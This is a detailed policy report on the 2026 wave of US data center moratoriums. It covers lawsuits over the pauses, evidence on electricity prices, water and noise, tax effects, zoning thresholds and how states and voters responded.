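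The dispute over the old rules continued after the pause ended. A Metro official had decided that those rules allowed the project, and the zoo and a council member challenged that decision before the Board of Zoning Appeals on 3 December (Elliott, 2026, *Zoo-Area Data Center Faces Setback*). The board found that DC BLOX had no vested right to build under the old rules and would have to meet the new ones (Focal News, 2026, *Nashville Zoning Board Deals Setback to DC BLOX Data Center Near Zoo*). The company can appeal to a state court.

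Other local governments backed down before a judge ruled. Hill County, Texas, rescinded its moratorium on 4 June, after a developer sued for $100 million. The moratorium had been in force for about two weeks, and the county replaced it with a checklist for developers, The Texas Tribune (2026) reported. In its complaint, the developer said officials had known they lacked the authority to impose the moratorium. It quoted the county's top elected official calling the proposal "illegal" before the vote, according to Texas Public Radio's *Hill County drops data center moratorium after lawsuit, adopts new review requirements* (2026).

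Hill County's problem was the limited power of Texas counties, not the length of its pause or the quality of the reasons for it. Lawyers at K&L Gates thought the county's quick repeal supported the developer's claim that Texas counties lack broad authority to halt projects (K&L Gates, *Facing a Federal Lawsuit Hill County Repeals Blanket Pause*, 2026). Commissioners in Hood County, Texas, had twice declined to adopt a pause because of similar doubts about their authority (Morton, *The Rack Report*, 2026).

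Government lawyers have stopped pauses elsewhere too. In Logan County, Illinois, the county board approved a 12-month moratorium in May while a company was proposing a $5 billion data center. The state's attorney, the county's chief legal officer, later declared the moratorium invalid, so the project could go to a vote as early as August (Olsen, 2026, *Data center moratorium declared invalid*). Commissioners in Forsyth County, North Carolina, rejected a proposed pause after their attorney warned of possible legal challenges (Laissle, 2026, *Forsyth rejects data center moratorium proposal over legal concerns*).

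Two other disputes concern pauses that came soon after an application. In Cave City, Kentucky, officials adopted a one-year moratorium days after a developer submitted plans for a 1.2-gigawatt campus, and the developer filed two lawsuits. In Gibraltar, Michigan, the developer Raeden applied in February 2026 to build a 100 MW data center on the site of a former steelworks, and the city approved its moratorium on 9 March. Raeden argues that the existing zoning allowed the project and that the city adopted the pause to defeat its application (Oladimeji, 2026, *Raeden Says Michigan Moratorium Unlawfully Halted Gibraltar Data Center Project*).

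Neither case had a reported ruling by early December. The Gibraltar suit matters more for the Michigan communities that paused in January, because a decision could clarify cities' authority to adopt moratoriums. It might also show how much evidence a developer needs to prove bad faith. Northville and the City of Saline would be in a better position than Gibraltar to answer a claim of bad faith, since neither had an application to block.

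## What the evidence says about energy, water, noise and local benefits

Imperial County lost in court because it could not show enough evidence of an immediate threat. Most local governments did not have to meet that test, but they gave similar reasons for pausing: electric bills, water, noise and doubts about how much a data center would benefit the community.

The evidence on electricity is the most extensive. Data centers are using much more electricity, and in at least one large region they have raised the wholesale price of power. But refusing a data center can do little to protect a city's residents from higher bills. Water use and noise depend more on the site and the equipment, so local officials have more influence over them.

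### How much electricity data centers use

*United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) estimates that US data centers used 192 terawatt-hours (trillion watt-hours) of electricity in 2024, or 4.7% of the national total. The researchers, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, used shipment data to estimate how many servers and other devices were in use, multiplied that by the power each one draws, and added the energy for cooling and other building systems. They left out cryptocurrency mining.

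In the central forecast, data centers would use 649 terawatt-hours in 2030, or 11.8% of US electricity, and account for about a third of the growth in US electricity demand from 2024 to 2030. The forecast range for their share of US electricity in 2030 is 9.5% to 15.3%.

EPRI, a research institute funded largely by electric utilities, counted construction projects instead of equipment. Its *Powering Intelligence 2026 FAQs* (2026) puts data centers' share of US electricity use in 2030 at 9% to 17%. The low figure assumes most projects under construction, and a quarter of those in advanced planning, will be running by then. The middle figure, 13%, assumes all the projects under construction open, along with three-quarters of those in advanced planning and a tenth of those at an early stage. The new projections are about 60% higher than EPRI's 2024 projections.

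The two methods give similar answers, but both depend on what companies now plan to buy or build. In early 2025, the International Energy Agency used a method much like the Berkeley one and forecast only about 430 terawatt-hours for 2030. The Berkeley forecast for 2030 also rose by more than 20% when the researchers assumed that AI servers answering users' requests were busier and drew more power while idle.

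Local officials face the same uncertainty when a developer names a figure in megawatts. Developers often apply in more places than they intend to build, and the data centers they do build rarely use all the power requested. Smith and colleagues estimate that data centers use about half of their grid connection capacity on average, because operators keep a large reserve for breakdowns and maintenance. A project with a 100 MW connection might average 50 MW, though the utility still has to be ready to supply the peak.

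### Whether they raise other customers' bills

A new data center can raise other customers' bills by adding to demand, because grid operators have to run more expensive power plants and utilities may have to build new ones. It can also lower bills, because it buys a lot of electricity and so spreads the fixed cost of existing plants and power lines over more sales. The net effect depends mainly on how much spare capacity the system has and what new capacity costs.

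Up to 2024, the second effect seems to have been at least as large as the first. *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (Watten, Bistline and Blanford, 2026) estimated that doubling a state's data center capacity lowered residential electricity prices by about 3.5%. It also calculated that data center growth from 2019 to 2024 left the average household's rates about 6% lower than they would otherwise have been.

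Simply comparing states could not have shown this, because developers may choose states where power is already cheap. The researchers, two of them from EPRI, got around this problem by using the 1947 interstate highway plan. Fiber-optic cables largely follow those highways and data centers need fast connections, so states with more planned highway attracted more data centers. The plan should have little other effect on electricity prices after adjusting for population and economic output.

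The method is clever, but highways also attract factories and warehouses, which could lower average electricity prices in the same way as data centers. The link between planned highways and data centers is also fairly weak by the usual statistical standard, although the researchers used a test designed for weak links. Watten and colleagues caution in their summary that the result depends on utilities being able to add capacity affordably and on the expected demand arriving and lasting, and that it may not hold for much larger AI campuses.

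*Are Data Centers Raising New Jersey’s Electric Bills?* (Garimella, 2026) describes a study of local effects on electric bills across 22,834 ZIP codes in 24 states from 2014 to 2024. Having a data center nearby added about $2.09 to a typical monthly bill, but this effect disappeared when the researchers controlled for other factors and compared whole utility territories. In an earlier account of the work, New Jersey State Policy Lab (2026) called the evidence for large local increases "weak, mixed, and small in magnitude".

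This is less reassuring than it sounds because utilities generally charge the same residential rates throughout their territory. A data center that raised everyone's rates would not make rates in its own ZIP code higher than elsewhere in the territory. The data also end in 2024, just before prices jumped in the country's largest power market.

### The price jump in PJM

PJM Interconnection runs the wholesale electricity market for all or part of 13 states, including Virginia and New Jersey, and the District of Columbia. It holds auctions in which power plant owners commit to being available when demand peaks, and customers ultimately pay for those commitments. The auction price rose from $28.92 per megawatt-day for 2024–25 to $269.92 for 2025–26. It was between $325 and $334 in each of the next three auctions, according to the State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM’s Capacity Market*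 (2026).

PJM's independent market monitor compared the cost of these auctions with and without data centers. It attributed $29.4 billion of the cost of the last four auctions, or 46.2%, to data centers (Monitoring Analytics, *Market Monitor Report*, 2026). In the first half of 2026, this accounted for $11.11 of the $114.50 cost of each megawatt-hour of wholesale power. A household that uses 900 kilowatt-hours a month would pay about $10 more a month if its utility passed on the full amount. The monitor's figures leave out any effect on energy prices or transmission costs (Utility Dive, 2026).

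In the December 2025 auction, the monitor attributed $6.5 billion of customers' costs to data centers, and about $6.2 billion of that was for facilities not yet built, Utility Dive reported. If developers cancel those projects, customers will have paid for capacity that nobody needed.

The findings from PJM do not contradict the research by Watten and colleagues, who studied years in which the grid had room to grow, whereas PJM was running short of power plants. They also measured effects within each state, and their test for effects on neighboring states was weak. In PJM, a data center in Virginia can raise bills in New Jersey, where bills rose 17% to 20% in June 2025.

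Madison, New Orleans, Kansas City, Roswell, Griffin and the four Michigan communities are outside PJM, so residents there do not pay its auction prices. But other grids can run short too. *Data centers and your electric bills* (Sherman, 2026), written for an Illinois consumer group, reports that capacity prices for one Illinois utility rose about 14-fold in two years in MISO, a neighboring market. MISO also includes Madison, New Orleans and most of Michigan.

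### What forecasts say about future bills

*Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices* (Zhou, Xia and colleagues, 2026) models what would happen in Texas if developers built all 371 data centers they had announced for 2030, with a combined load of 38.9 gigawatts. Household electricity would cost 1.64 cents more per kilowatt-hour from May to October, or about $16 more a month for a home using 1,000 kilowatt-hours. Higher wholesale prices would account for 68% of the increase and new transmission lines for the rest.

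The size of the increase depended heavily on where companies built power plants. If they could put new gas plants beside the data centers, the increase fell to 0.92 cents. It also depended on how many data centers opened. With three-quarters of the announced load, the wholesale part of the increase was about a third smaller.

In *Data center boom expected to raise electricity component of PCE inflation*, Kay, Kilian and Taylor of the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas make a national forecast with more cautious assumptions. They estimate that if 30% to 60% of proposed capacity connects to the grid, data centers would add 0.04 to 0.13 percentage points to annual inflation in 2030. Electricity makes up only 1.27% of consumer spending, so this corresponds to an increase of roughly 3% to 10% in retail electricity prices. Slower growth in wind and solar power could nearly double the effect.

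Regulators can shift some of these costs back to data centers by charging them separate rates. The consulting firm E3 modeled the rate that Dominion Energy Virginia has designed for very large customers, and in most scenarios a data center would pay more than it costs to serve. CloudHQ, a data center company, sponsored that research, according to E3's *What Dominion’s Residential Rates Would Have Been Without Data Centers* (2026). A separate rate can recover the cost of a substation or power line fairly precisely, but it is less useful against a rise in the market price of power, which everyone pays.

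Data centers are also only one reason bills have gone up. US residential electricity prices rose by more than twice the rate of inflation in 2025, according to *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States* (Rivera Rivota, Weigelt and Simon Guevara, 2026). The paper found different causes in different regions, including storm repairs, aging equipment and fuel prices. In California, wildfire costs account for about 17% of what utilities need to collect from customers.

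For a city council, the most important finding is that these costs cross local boundaries. Sherman's group supports local control over where data centers go, but he warns that residents who block one nearby will still pay higher bills if the region runs short of power. A developer that Madison turned away could build elsewhere on the same grid and affect prices about as much. One city's pause will not hold down bills, though pauses might if they were common enough to reduce total construction across a region.

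### Water at the site and at the power plant

Nearly all the electricity a data center uses turns into heat, which the operator has to remove. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (2026), a study of data centers and public water systems, describes two stages of cooling. First, air or liquid carries heat from the servers to the building's main cooling equipment. Then that equipment releases the heat outdoors, either by evaporating water or by blowing air over coils, as a car radiator does.

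Evaporative cooling can use a lot of water. Each liter that evaporates carries away about two-thirds of a kilowatt-hour of heat, so a data center drawing a steady 100 MW and cooled entirely by evaporation would lose nearly a million gallons a day. At 15 MW, the likely load of Madison's largest permitted building at ordinary densities, it would lose about 140,000 gallons a day. A data center with only dry cooling would lose almost none.

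The term "closed loop" is confusing because it can refer to either stage of cooling. Many data centers circulate the same liquid past their servers for years, which consumes almost no water, but they may still evaporate large amounts to release the heat outdoors. A closed-loop requirement like Athens-Clarke County's therefore saves water only if it covers the equipment that releases the heat. A limit in gallons per day would be clearer.

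Reported figures for individual sites also measure different things:

| Site | Gallons a day | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| Google, The Dalles, Oregon | About 970,000 | Average use in 2021, from city records |
| University of Michigan, Ypsilanti Township | Up to 500,000 | The university's estimate of maximum use |
| Thor Equities, Augusta Township, Michigan | 1 million | Reported demand of a proposed project |
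| Newest campuses of several large companies | Up to 8 million | Capacity reserved in agreements with water utilities |

Only the Google figure measures water that a data center used. The reserved capacity reported in *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* is the most a campus could take once complete. But a utility has to build for that maximum. An operator that uses evaporative cooling will approach it on the hottest days, when other customers also need the most water. Some of the reserved capacity will not be available until 2031 because the utilities have to expand first.

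Dry cooling saves water at the data center but uses more electricity, and many power plants need water for cooling. *Data center cooling choices shift water impacts across the grid* (2026) explains that changing the cooling method can shift water use from the data center to power plants in a different river basin. The size of the shift depends on the type of power plant, since wind and solar farms need very little water. *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers* (2026) finds that where the grid relies heavily on steam-driven plants, water use at those plants can exceed use at the data center.

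A city that requires dry cooling is therefore likely to protect its own water supply while increasing demand on the grid and possibly on another community's river. This can still be worthwhile, because closed-loop systems can use as little as a tenth of the water that older designs use, as Garimella reports, and the power plants may be in places with more water.

A gallon of water matters much more in some places than in others, so *Balancing Bits and Drops* (2026) weights each gallon by how scarce water is in the county that supplies it. It counts the water used by power plants as well as by the data center, so a site in a wet county can still score badly if its electricity is generated in a dry one.

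The effect of a data center's water use also depends on local pipes and treatment plants. Google used more than a quarter of the city's water in The Dalles, although the city lies beside the Columbia River. Officials in New Orleans and Ypsilanti Township were also concerned about treatment capacity. A council therefore learns little from a figure in gallons until its water utility compares that figure with spare capacity on a hot day.

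### Noise, distance and backup generators

Cooling fans run day and night, so neighbors can find them more disturbing than louder but brief noises. Backup generators are louder but usually run only during tests and power failures.

Sound from a compact source falls by about six decibels each time the distance doubles. Ten identical machines together are about ten decibels louder than one. These two rules allow a rough test of the buffers that cities have proposed.

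Suppose a data center's cooling equipment measures 75 decibels at 50 feet. Suppose it also has 20 diesel generators in sound-reducing enclosures, each rated at 75 decibels at 23 feet, a common specification. Over open ground, with no walls in the way, the levels would be roughly:

| Source | At 300 feet | At 500 feet | At 1,000 feet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling equipment | 59 decibels | 55 decibels | 49 decibels |
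| One generator, during a test | 53 decibels | 48 decibels | 42 decibels |
| All 20 generators, during a power failure | 66 decibels | 61 decibels | 55 decibels |

At 500 feet, the cooling equipment would just meet the 55-decibel limit that Saline Township negotiated for The Barn. At 300 feet, it would exceed that limit but meet the 65-decibel limit in the township's draft ordinance. It would be audible at both distances, since a quiet residential street at night can be below 40 decibels.

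Increasing the distance between a data center and nearby homes from 300 to 500 feet cuts the sound reaching them by between four and five decibels. Installing about three times as much of the same equipment would cancel out that reduction. A buffer that works for a 15 MW building may therefore be too small for a campus, and a city needs a decibel limit as well as a minimum distance.

Noise at real sites varies. Walls and quieter fans can reduce it considerably, but the sound of a long row of fans fades more slowly with distance than that of a single machine. Low-pitched sound also travels farther and passes through walls more easily than high-pitched sound. DeKalb County's draft addressed low-pitched sound by adding C-weighted measurements to the usual ones.

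Madison's proposed residential buffer could miss some of the noisiest buildings because it depends on floor area. A 49,000-square-foot building full of powerful equipment would need only a noise plan and walls around its equipment, not a buffer, even though it could require more cooling than a 75,000-square-foot one.

Diesel generators also emit nitrogen oxides and fine particles. A few hours of testing each month produce far less pollution than continuous operation, so data centers that generate their own power every day are the greater concern. In the model by Zhou and colleagues, building gas plants beside data centers nearly halved the increase in household electricity costs. But in the same model, companies would build those plants at 44 of the 51 places where data centers connect to the grid, exposing people nearby to exhaust and noise.

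### Jobs, taxes and exemptions

Data centers employ many people during construction and few afterward. Virginia has the country's largest concentration of them, and its legislature's auditor, the Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission, studied the industry in *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024). The report found that a typical 250,000-square-foot data center had about 50 full-time workers, around half of them contractors. Construction took 12 to 18 months and employed up to 1,500 people at its peak.

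That is one permanent worker for every 5,000 square feet, whereas an office building often has one for every few hundred. At the Virginia ratio, the largest data center allowed under Madison's proposed rules would employ about 15 people, and a 500,000-square-foot building in Kansas City would employ about 100. Derek Wood, the Roswell resident who expected few jobs, was largely right about the numbers but wrong that most of the workers would be security guards, because data centers also need technicians and engineers.

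A small workforce matters less if the data center brings in a lot of tax. In DeForest, QTS would have guaranteed local bodies about $12 million a year. At The Barn, Oracle requested a 50% tax cut worth $147 million a year, which implies a full bill of about $294 million. Saline Township's decision to grant a much smaller cut was worth more than $125 million a year to local governments and schools, over 12 times the one-off $10 million investment in the township's settlement. The annual amount will probably fall, because computer equipment loses value quickly.

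A data center can be a poor deal for the state even when it is an excellent one for the county or township that hosts it. Virginia's sales tax exemption for data center equipment saved companies about $928 million in fiscal year 2023, according to the state's auditor. The state gave up most of that revenue, while the host counties collected property tax on the buildings. Michigan similarly exempts large data centers from its use tax, but townships can still tax their property.

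Local incentives can reverse this, as critics of Port KC's tax breaks fear. To judge a project's worth, a council should compare the tax the project will pay after every exemption with the cost of serving it, and consider what else could use the land. Other uses matter much more in downtown Kansas City or on Madison's scarce industrial land than on a large site that nobody else wants.

### Floor area or megawatts?

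The more power a data center draws, the more heat and cooling noise it produces and the more backup generators it needs. Most of the rules that followed the January pauses are based on floor area. Data centers of the same size do not draw similar amounts of power, so floor area is a poor substitute for power draw.

A low estimate of power density for a new project is about 200 watts per square foot, the figure for Project Sail in Georgia. A high estimate can be based on the equipment now going into AI data centers. One Nvidia NVL72 rack, a cabinet holding 72 AI chips, draws roughly 120 kilowatts. If each rack takes up 120 square feet, including its share of the aisles, cooling equipment and electrical rooms, the building draws about 1,000 watts per square foot. That spacing is an assumption, and a developer might spread the racks out more.

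| Floor area | Where the figure is used | At 200 watts per sq ft | At 1,000 watts per sq ft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 sq ft | Threshold for Madison's pause | 2 MW | 10 MW |
| 75,000 sq ft | Madison's proposed maximum | 15 MW | 75 MW |
| 500,000 sq ft | Kansas City's threshold for large format uses | 100 MW | 500 MW |

A building that meets Madison's size limit could therefore draw anywhere from 15 to 75 MW. An older data center full of ordinary servers might draw much less than 15 MW. The gap is likely to widen, since Smith and colleagues expect densely packed systems like the NVL72 to grow from about 4% of the servers shipped in 2025 to nearly 17% in 2030.

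In April 2026, four companies approached Seattle's electric utility about building five data centers with a combined maximum demand of 369 MW, according to Seattle City Council's *City Council passes emergency data center moratorium and policy framework*. On 9 June, the council adopted a one-year pause on data centers with a capacity of more than 20 megavolt-amperes (MVA). Electrical equipment rated at 20 MVA can supply at most 20 MW.

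A building would reach Seattle's threshold at 100,000 square feet with Project Sail's density, but at only 20,000 square feet with the higher density. Seattle's rule treats the two buildings alike, which is appropriate if the concern is the electric grid. Madison's proposed rules would prohibit the larger building and allow the smaller one, even in some employment districts.

A power threshold also has gaps. GeekWire's *This is Seattle's position on AI* reports that about 30 smaller data centers operate in the city and each may expand by up to 20 MVA. If all of them expanded by the full amount, they would add about 600 MVA, well over the 369 MW that prompted the pause. Few downtown buildings have room for that much equipment, but the exemption is still generous. A developer could also propose several new data centers just under the threshold. Savannah's draft would count the power of related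 buildings together to prevent this.

The right threshold also depends on the grid. New York State's pause, adopted in July, starts at 50 MW, according to *How to Use Your Community's Data Center Moratorium* (Jackson and Bernard, 2026). Seattle's pause would apply to a 40 MW project, but New York's would not. That difference makes sense if Seattle is protecting one city's utility and New York is concerned with the largest campuses in the state.

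Floor area is still the better measure of how much land a building takes from other uses and how large it will look from the street. New Orleans planning staff proposed limiting both floor area and power, which is the strongest approach where the law allows it. Wisconsin law may not allow this, since Madison cannot regulate energy use through zoning.

The City of Seattle's *An ordinance relating to land use and zoning* (2026) directs the city's permitting department to require a figure for electrical capacity in every land use application. A city that is not allowed to limit a building's power might still be able to ask for this figure and use it to judge the noise plan.

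### Which problems zoning can solve

Zoning works best on effects that weaken with distance. It is poorly suited to costs that spread through a power grid or a state budget, which is also what New Orleans planning staff concluded about utilities. The division below is typical, though state law varies:

| Concern | What local zoning can do | Who controls the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Noise from fans and generators | Set distances, walls and decibel limits | Local noise inspectors |
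| Loss of farmland, industrial sites or downtown space | Choose the districts and limit building size | Mostly a local decision |
| Generator exhaust | Keep generators away from homes, and in some places ban daily use | State air quality regulators |
| Water used at the site | Require efficient cooling, where state law allows | Water utilities and state permit agencies |
| Water used at power plants | Nothing directly | Power companies and state regulators |
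| Electric bills and grid capacity | Very little | State utility commissions and regional grid operators |
| Tax exemptions | Nothing directly | State legislatures, local councils and development agencies |

Some cities have powers beyond zoning. New Orleans regulates its electric utility, and Seattle owns both its electric and its water utility. In its ordinance, Seattle's council asked both utilities to propose ways to keep data centers from raising other customers' costs. The electric utility's proposals are due by 1 July 2026 and the water utility's by 30 October. The permitting department has until January 2027 to propose zoning rules on matters such as spacing and building design. A separate team is due to finish work in February on noise, air pollution, jobs and community benefits, some of which may have to be voluntary.

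Madison has to rely on the state for most of this. It can require a data center to be in an industrial district 500 feet from the nearest homes, but the Public Service Commission of Wisconsin will decide what the data center pays for power.

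## How the pauses spread, and how states, voters and opponents responded

Cities like Madison depend on their states to deal with power prices and tax exemptions, but for most of 2026 state lawmakers acted more slowly than local officials. By October, several hundred cities, towns and counties had adopted pauses or bans. New York, Texas and Oregon had begun withholding some state approvals. By early November, voters had favored tighter control in nearly every local ballot measure on data centers.

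Opponents of the pauses warn of lost revenue, uncertainty for builders and slower progress in AI. One detailed audit found that local pauses were likely to delay only three large projects, though they could affect later projects more.

### How many places paused

Local governments have no central system for reporting moratoriums (Adhikari, 2026, *Data Center Moratorium 2026 Tracker*). National totals therefore come from companies, research groups and news outlets, and they differ widely.

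Interconnected Capital, a technology hedge fund, tracks the pauses in force. Its newsletter, Interconnected, reported 55 in April 2026. The Miami Herald reported more than 60 in early June, and Engineering Inc.'s *Pausing Progress?* reported 127 in July, up from 116 two weeks earlier. The newsletter reported 183 in early August. Some of this increase probably came from the fund finding pauses it had missed. In late April, mjbommar's inventory already listed 29 in force in Michigan alone, more than half of the fund's national total that month.

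News outlets also read the same tracker differently. Deseret News (2026) reported 69 active moratoriums for April. Tom's Hardware described the list as 50 active pauses, four permanent bans, three proposals and several other entries, including expired pauses. The figure of 69 seems to include every entry.

Other organizations use different definitions. S&P Global cites a count of local moratoriums by the Bipartisan Policy Center, a think tank. Route Fifty's *Many localities have tried data center moratoriums, tracker finds* (2026) describes a National League of Cities tracker that includes failed attempts. Both totals are clearly too low, because Michigan had at least 52 communities with pauses by late June, and Route Fifty cites a Georgia Tech tracker showing that almost 40 local governments in Georgia had approved pauses.

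The higher totals cover more years or more kinds of rules. *Local backlash led to more than 300 US data center bans* (Chang, 2026) counts measures going back to 2023, although most date from 2026. *Data-centre bans top 500 as New York and Texas join in* (Stan, 2026) includes places that "restrict" data centers, which could mean permanent zoning limits. Adhikari's total comes from GatherGov, a company that monitors the meeting records of more than 9,000 local governments. *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers* (ABC 10 News San Diego, 2026) counts places that have passed a moratorium or a ban.

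| Date (2026) | Total | What it includes | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 June | More than 300 | Temporary and permanent bans since 2023 | Chang |
| 29 July | 54 | Local moratoriums | S&P Global |
| August | At least 76 | Attempted moratoriums and bans, most of them successful | Route Fifty |
| 10 August | More than 500 | Towns and counties that block or restrict data centers | Stan |
| 10 September | 632 | Pauses found in local meeting records | Adhikari |
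| 7 October | Nearly 500 | Moratoriums and bans passed | ABC 10 News San Diego |

The October figure is probably the best guide to how many places had passed pauses, because it leaves out proposals. Fewer places would have had a pause in force at any one time, since many of the early pauses had expired.

The early restrictions were concentrated in the Midwest and South, according to Chang. Aton's *Coming to a county near you* (2026) reports that most states had at least one local pause by August. LAist's *California cities pull the plug on data centers* (2026) counted at least 26 resolutions, moratoriums or bans that California communities had passed or proposed since June.

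Many of the newer pauses, like Madison's, came before any local proposal. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) lists several. Superior, Wisconsin, adopted a one-year moratorium in June after Google proposed a $2 billion data center across the state line in Hermantown, Minnesota. Harpersville, Alabama, adopted a six-month one in August because developers had approached neighboring communities. A project proposed in one town can therefore lead several others to adopt pauses, and when one town does so, its neighbors have reason to expect the next proposal.

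### New York acts, and other states hesitate

On 14 July 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed an executive order that paused permits for data centers drawing 50 MW or more. The pause can last up to a year. Jackson and Bernard call it the country's first statewide moratorium on hyperscale data centers. Hochul's stated purpose, much like that of the local pauses, was to give the state time to write rules that protect utility customers, the environment, the grid and nearby communities.

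The state legislature had passed a broader one-year moratorium, according to Bisnow. It covered data centers of 20 MW or more and applied to starting operations as well as siting and construction. Hochul's order leaves projects between 20 and 50 MW to the usual state and local process. At Project Sail's density, a 50 MW building would be about 250,000 square feet.

Maine had come close to acting first. Its legislature passed a statewide moratorium, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it on 24 April. Mills supported a temporary pause and would have signed the bill if it had exempted a development already under way at a former paper mill in the town of Jay, according to the Rockefeller Institute of Government (2026). A statewide pause is likely to block a project that some community wants, a problem that a town with no pending project doesn't face.

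At least 15 states had considered a moratorium by late July, S&P Global reported. One Oklahoma bill would have stopped new data centers until November 2029, and South Carolina lawmakers proposed freezing permits until the state had a full set of rules, according to NationofChange's *States introduce temporary moratoriums, strict conditional restrictions pausing new construction* (2026). Georgia's two proposed moratoriums failed. In June, Collins (2026) wrote in *As data center worries grow, here is every US state* that state bills were struggling while local restrictions were succeeding. Aton found that governors and legislators elsewhere were reluctant to do the same as New York, even after its order.

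Texas and Oregon then took narrower steps, which Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen (2026), in *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan*, describe for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data center forecasts to investors:

- **Texas** began an audit of requests to connect to the grid on 3 August. On 21 September it also froze permits from the state's environmental regulator, which affected data centers that planned to generate their own power.
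- **Oregon** had frozen the use of state land for data centers. On 9 October it extended the freeze to air and water-discharge permits, until 1 July 2027.

Both states used powers that most cities lack. The Texas freeze matters most to the industry because SemiAnalysis expects the state to account for almost 30% of the data center capacity the US adds in 2028. The state's grid operator aims to file its audit report on 10 December, but permits will restart only if the governor decides to reopen them. The state is also reviewing water use.

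### Could Congress or a state override local pauses?

It is unclear whether anyone in Congress or a state legislature has introduced a bill specifically to override local data center pauses. In August, Morgan Stanley expected the federal government to support construction through permitting reform, energy policy and industrial incentives. But it described local decisions as a constraint that federal policy could not reach, according to Fortune (2026).

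Congress may have the power to limit local data center bans. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 let local governments keep deciding where cell towers go but barred them from effectively prohibiting wireless service, and Congress could try a similar rule for data centers. States could act more easily, since cities and counties get their zoning powers from state law. Michigan's rule against exclusionary zoning already limits local bans, although lawmakers did not write it with data centers in mind.

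At a White House event in the summer, President Donald Trump urged elected officials to agree to developers' demands, Route Fifty reported. He said a mayor or governor with the chance to get a big data center should take it, adding, "I would absolutely want it."

Some critics of data center restrictions would probably oppose an override. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told Route Fifty that policymakers should improve the grid instead of singling out data centers. But she said that local communities were best placed to weigh the benefits and drawbacks of each project.

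### What voters decided

Voters in 13 states faced at least 50 local ballot measures on data centers in 2026, 41 of them scheduled for the general election on 3 November. By the next day they had decided 47, and 46 of the results favored tighter control, according to figures from the election reference site Ballotpedia cited in *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (Greenwood, 2026). In those 46, voters either approved new restrictions or rejected proposals that would have encouraged development.

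The lopsided result is a tally of measures, so narrow and large wins count equally. A majority in each community like the 55% in Marquette's Wisconsin poll would be enough to win almost every measure. Measures also tend to reach the ballot where a project has already caused a dispute, so these voters may be more hostile to data centers than the country as a whole.

Some of the ballot measures covered issues other than moratoriums. In September, Data Center Watch described measures on zoning, energy and water use, noise limits, and financial guarantees for tax breaks. Some would require voters to approve new projects. Voting for any of these shows support for more local control, but a person could want strict noise limits and still oppose a year-long freeze.

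Candidates in both parties also called for restrictions. Barkin and colleagues looked at the 20 nominees for governor in ten states where they expect a lot of construction in 2028. Nine wanted a pause on new construction and the other 11 wanted conditions, with a roughly even split by party. Data Center Watch had found limited evidence that a candidate's position on data centers consistently decided elections.

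### Bans, extensions and case-by-case approval

Some places have gone from a pause to a ban. St. Charles, Missouri, which moved in August 2025 to stop projects for a year, now has a permanent ban, Route Fifty reports. Monterey Park, California, and Marshall County, Indiana, also have permanent bans. In September 2026, Woodford County adopted the first permanent ban in Kentucky, according to Urbano (2026), in *Data Centers*.

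Groton, Connecticut, paused data centers larger than 5,000 square feet for a year and later banned those larger than 12,500, according to the AI Now Institute's *Enact a Temporary Pause on New Data Center Developments (Moratoriums)*. Madison and New Orleans are now considering the same approach, but Groton's size limit is about one-sixth as large as theirs.

Independence County, Arkansas, has a moratorium through 2031. Officials cited the limited local water supply, although no developer had proposed a specific project. A pause of more than four years is hard to distinguish from a ban, and it far exceeds the one-year mark that the US Supreme Court flagged in the Lake Tahoe case.

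Elsewhere, officials needed more time. On 9 November, the council in Edmond, Oklahoma, voted 5–0 to extend its pause until 30 June 2027. The same day, the council in Marshalltown, Iowa, debated its proposed rules for more than three hours and sent part of them back to the planning commission. Marshalltown's four-month pause, adopted in August, had only about a month left.

Elon Musk's SpaceXAI has driven rapid data center growth in Memphis. On 20 October the city's council rejected a longer pause in a 6–6 tie, then approved a 135-day pause by seven votes to five, Greenwood reports. Greenwood says the rejected pause would have lasted 18 months, but CBS News' *Memphis fails to pass 1-year data center moratorium* says a year.

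Since 29 October, data center developers in San Antonio have needed the city council's permission for each project before starting construction, according to Sundeen (2026, *San Antonio leaders will now have to OK every new data center*). Prince William County, Virginia, was also moving to end by-right development in September, Urbano reports.

On 12 November the Minneapolis council voted 7–6 to allow new data centers only in existing buildings in two downtown zoning districts, and to require council approval for each one. MPR News' *Minneapolis City Council votes to require case-by-case approval of new data centers* (2026) describes this as a compromise between members who wanted a complete ban and members who saw some benefit in small data centers.

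Council member Aurin Chowdhury said case-by-case votes would let the council consider what each data center was for, such as AI surveillance. Such votes would also make it harder for developers to predict what the city would accept, since the council could reject a project that met every written standard.

Council members said Mayor Jacob Frey opposed case-by-case votes. He could veto the ordinance, and the council would need nine votes to override him, two more than the ordinance received. Members planned to meet again on 20 November, a day before the city's moratorium expired. It is unclear whether the ordinance survived.

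A few cities have negotiated with developers instead. Route Fifty reports that St. Louis obtained about $15 million in community benefits for one proposed project, including money for transportation and environmental justice programs. The developer also agreed to hiring and wage targets.

### Arguments against pauses, and the replies

Supporters of data centers often point to tax revenue and jobs. Elizabeth Shaffer, who voted against the Minneapolis ordinance, argued that when downtown buildings lose value, homeowners and renters pay more of the city's taxes. She thought a few small data centers in empty buildings could reverse some of that shift and provide work for union tradespeople. Chowdhury answered that the council could not ask residents to "just trust an industry" that had caused so much concern about livability.

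Shaffer's argument is stronger against a ban than against a pause. A city that pauses for a year and then approves a project loses about a year of revenue. The loss is much larger if the developer builds somewhere else.

That risk is real because developers care so much about speed. Breana Wheeler of BREEAM USA, which sets standards for sustainable buildings, said that from the industry's perspective a moratorium "might as well be a ban", according to CommercialSearch's *How Significant Is the Backlash Against Data Centers?*. But she did not dismiss moratorium supporters as opponents of any building near their homes, and she thought developers should do more to explain their plans and how they would manage the risks.

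Aton adds that differing local rules make projects slower and more expensive, and that companies have to lobby hundreds of local governments. Pauses may reduce uncertainty for developers in the long run if they produce clear standards. Case-by-case approval reduces it less. Barkin and colleagues worry less about candidates who want conditions than about those who want a pause, because a developer can meet conditions, such as paying for grid upgrades or changing a cooling system, and then build.

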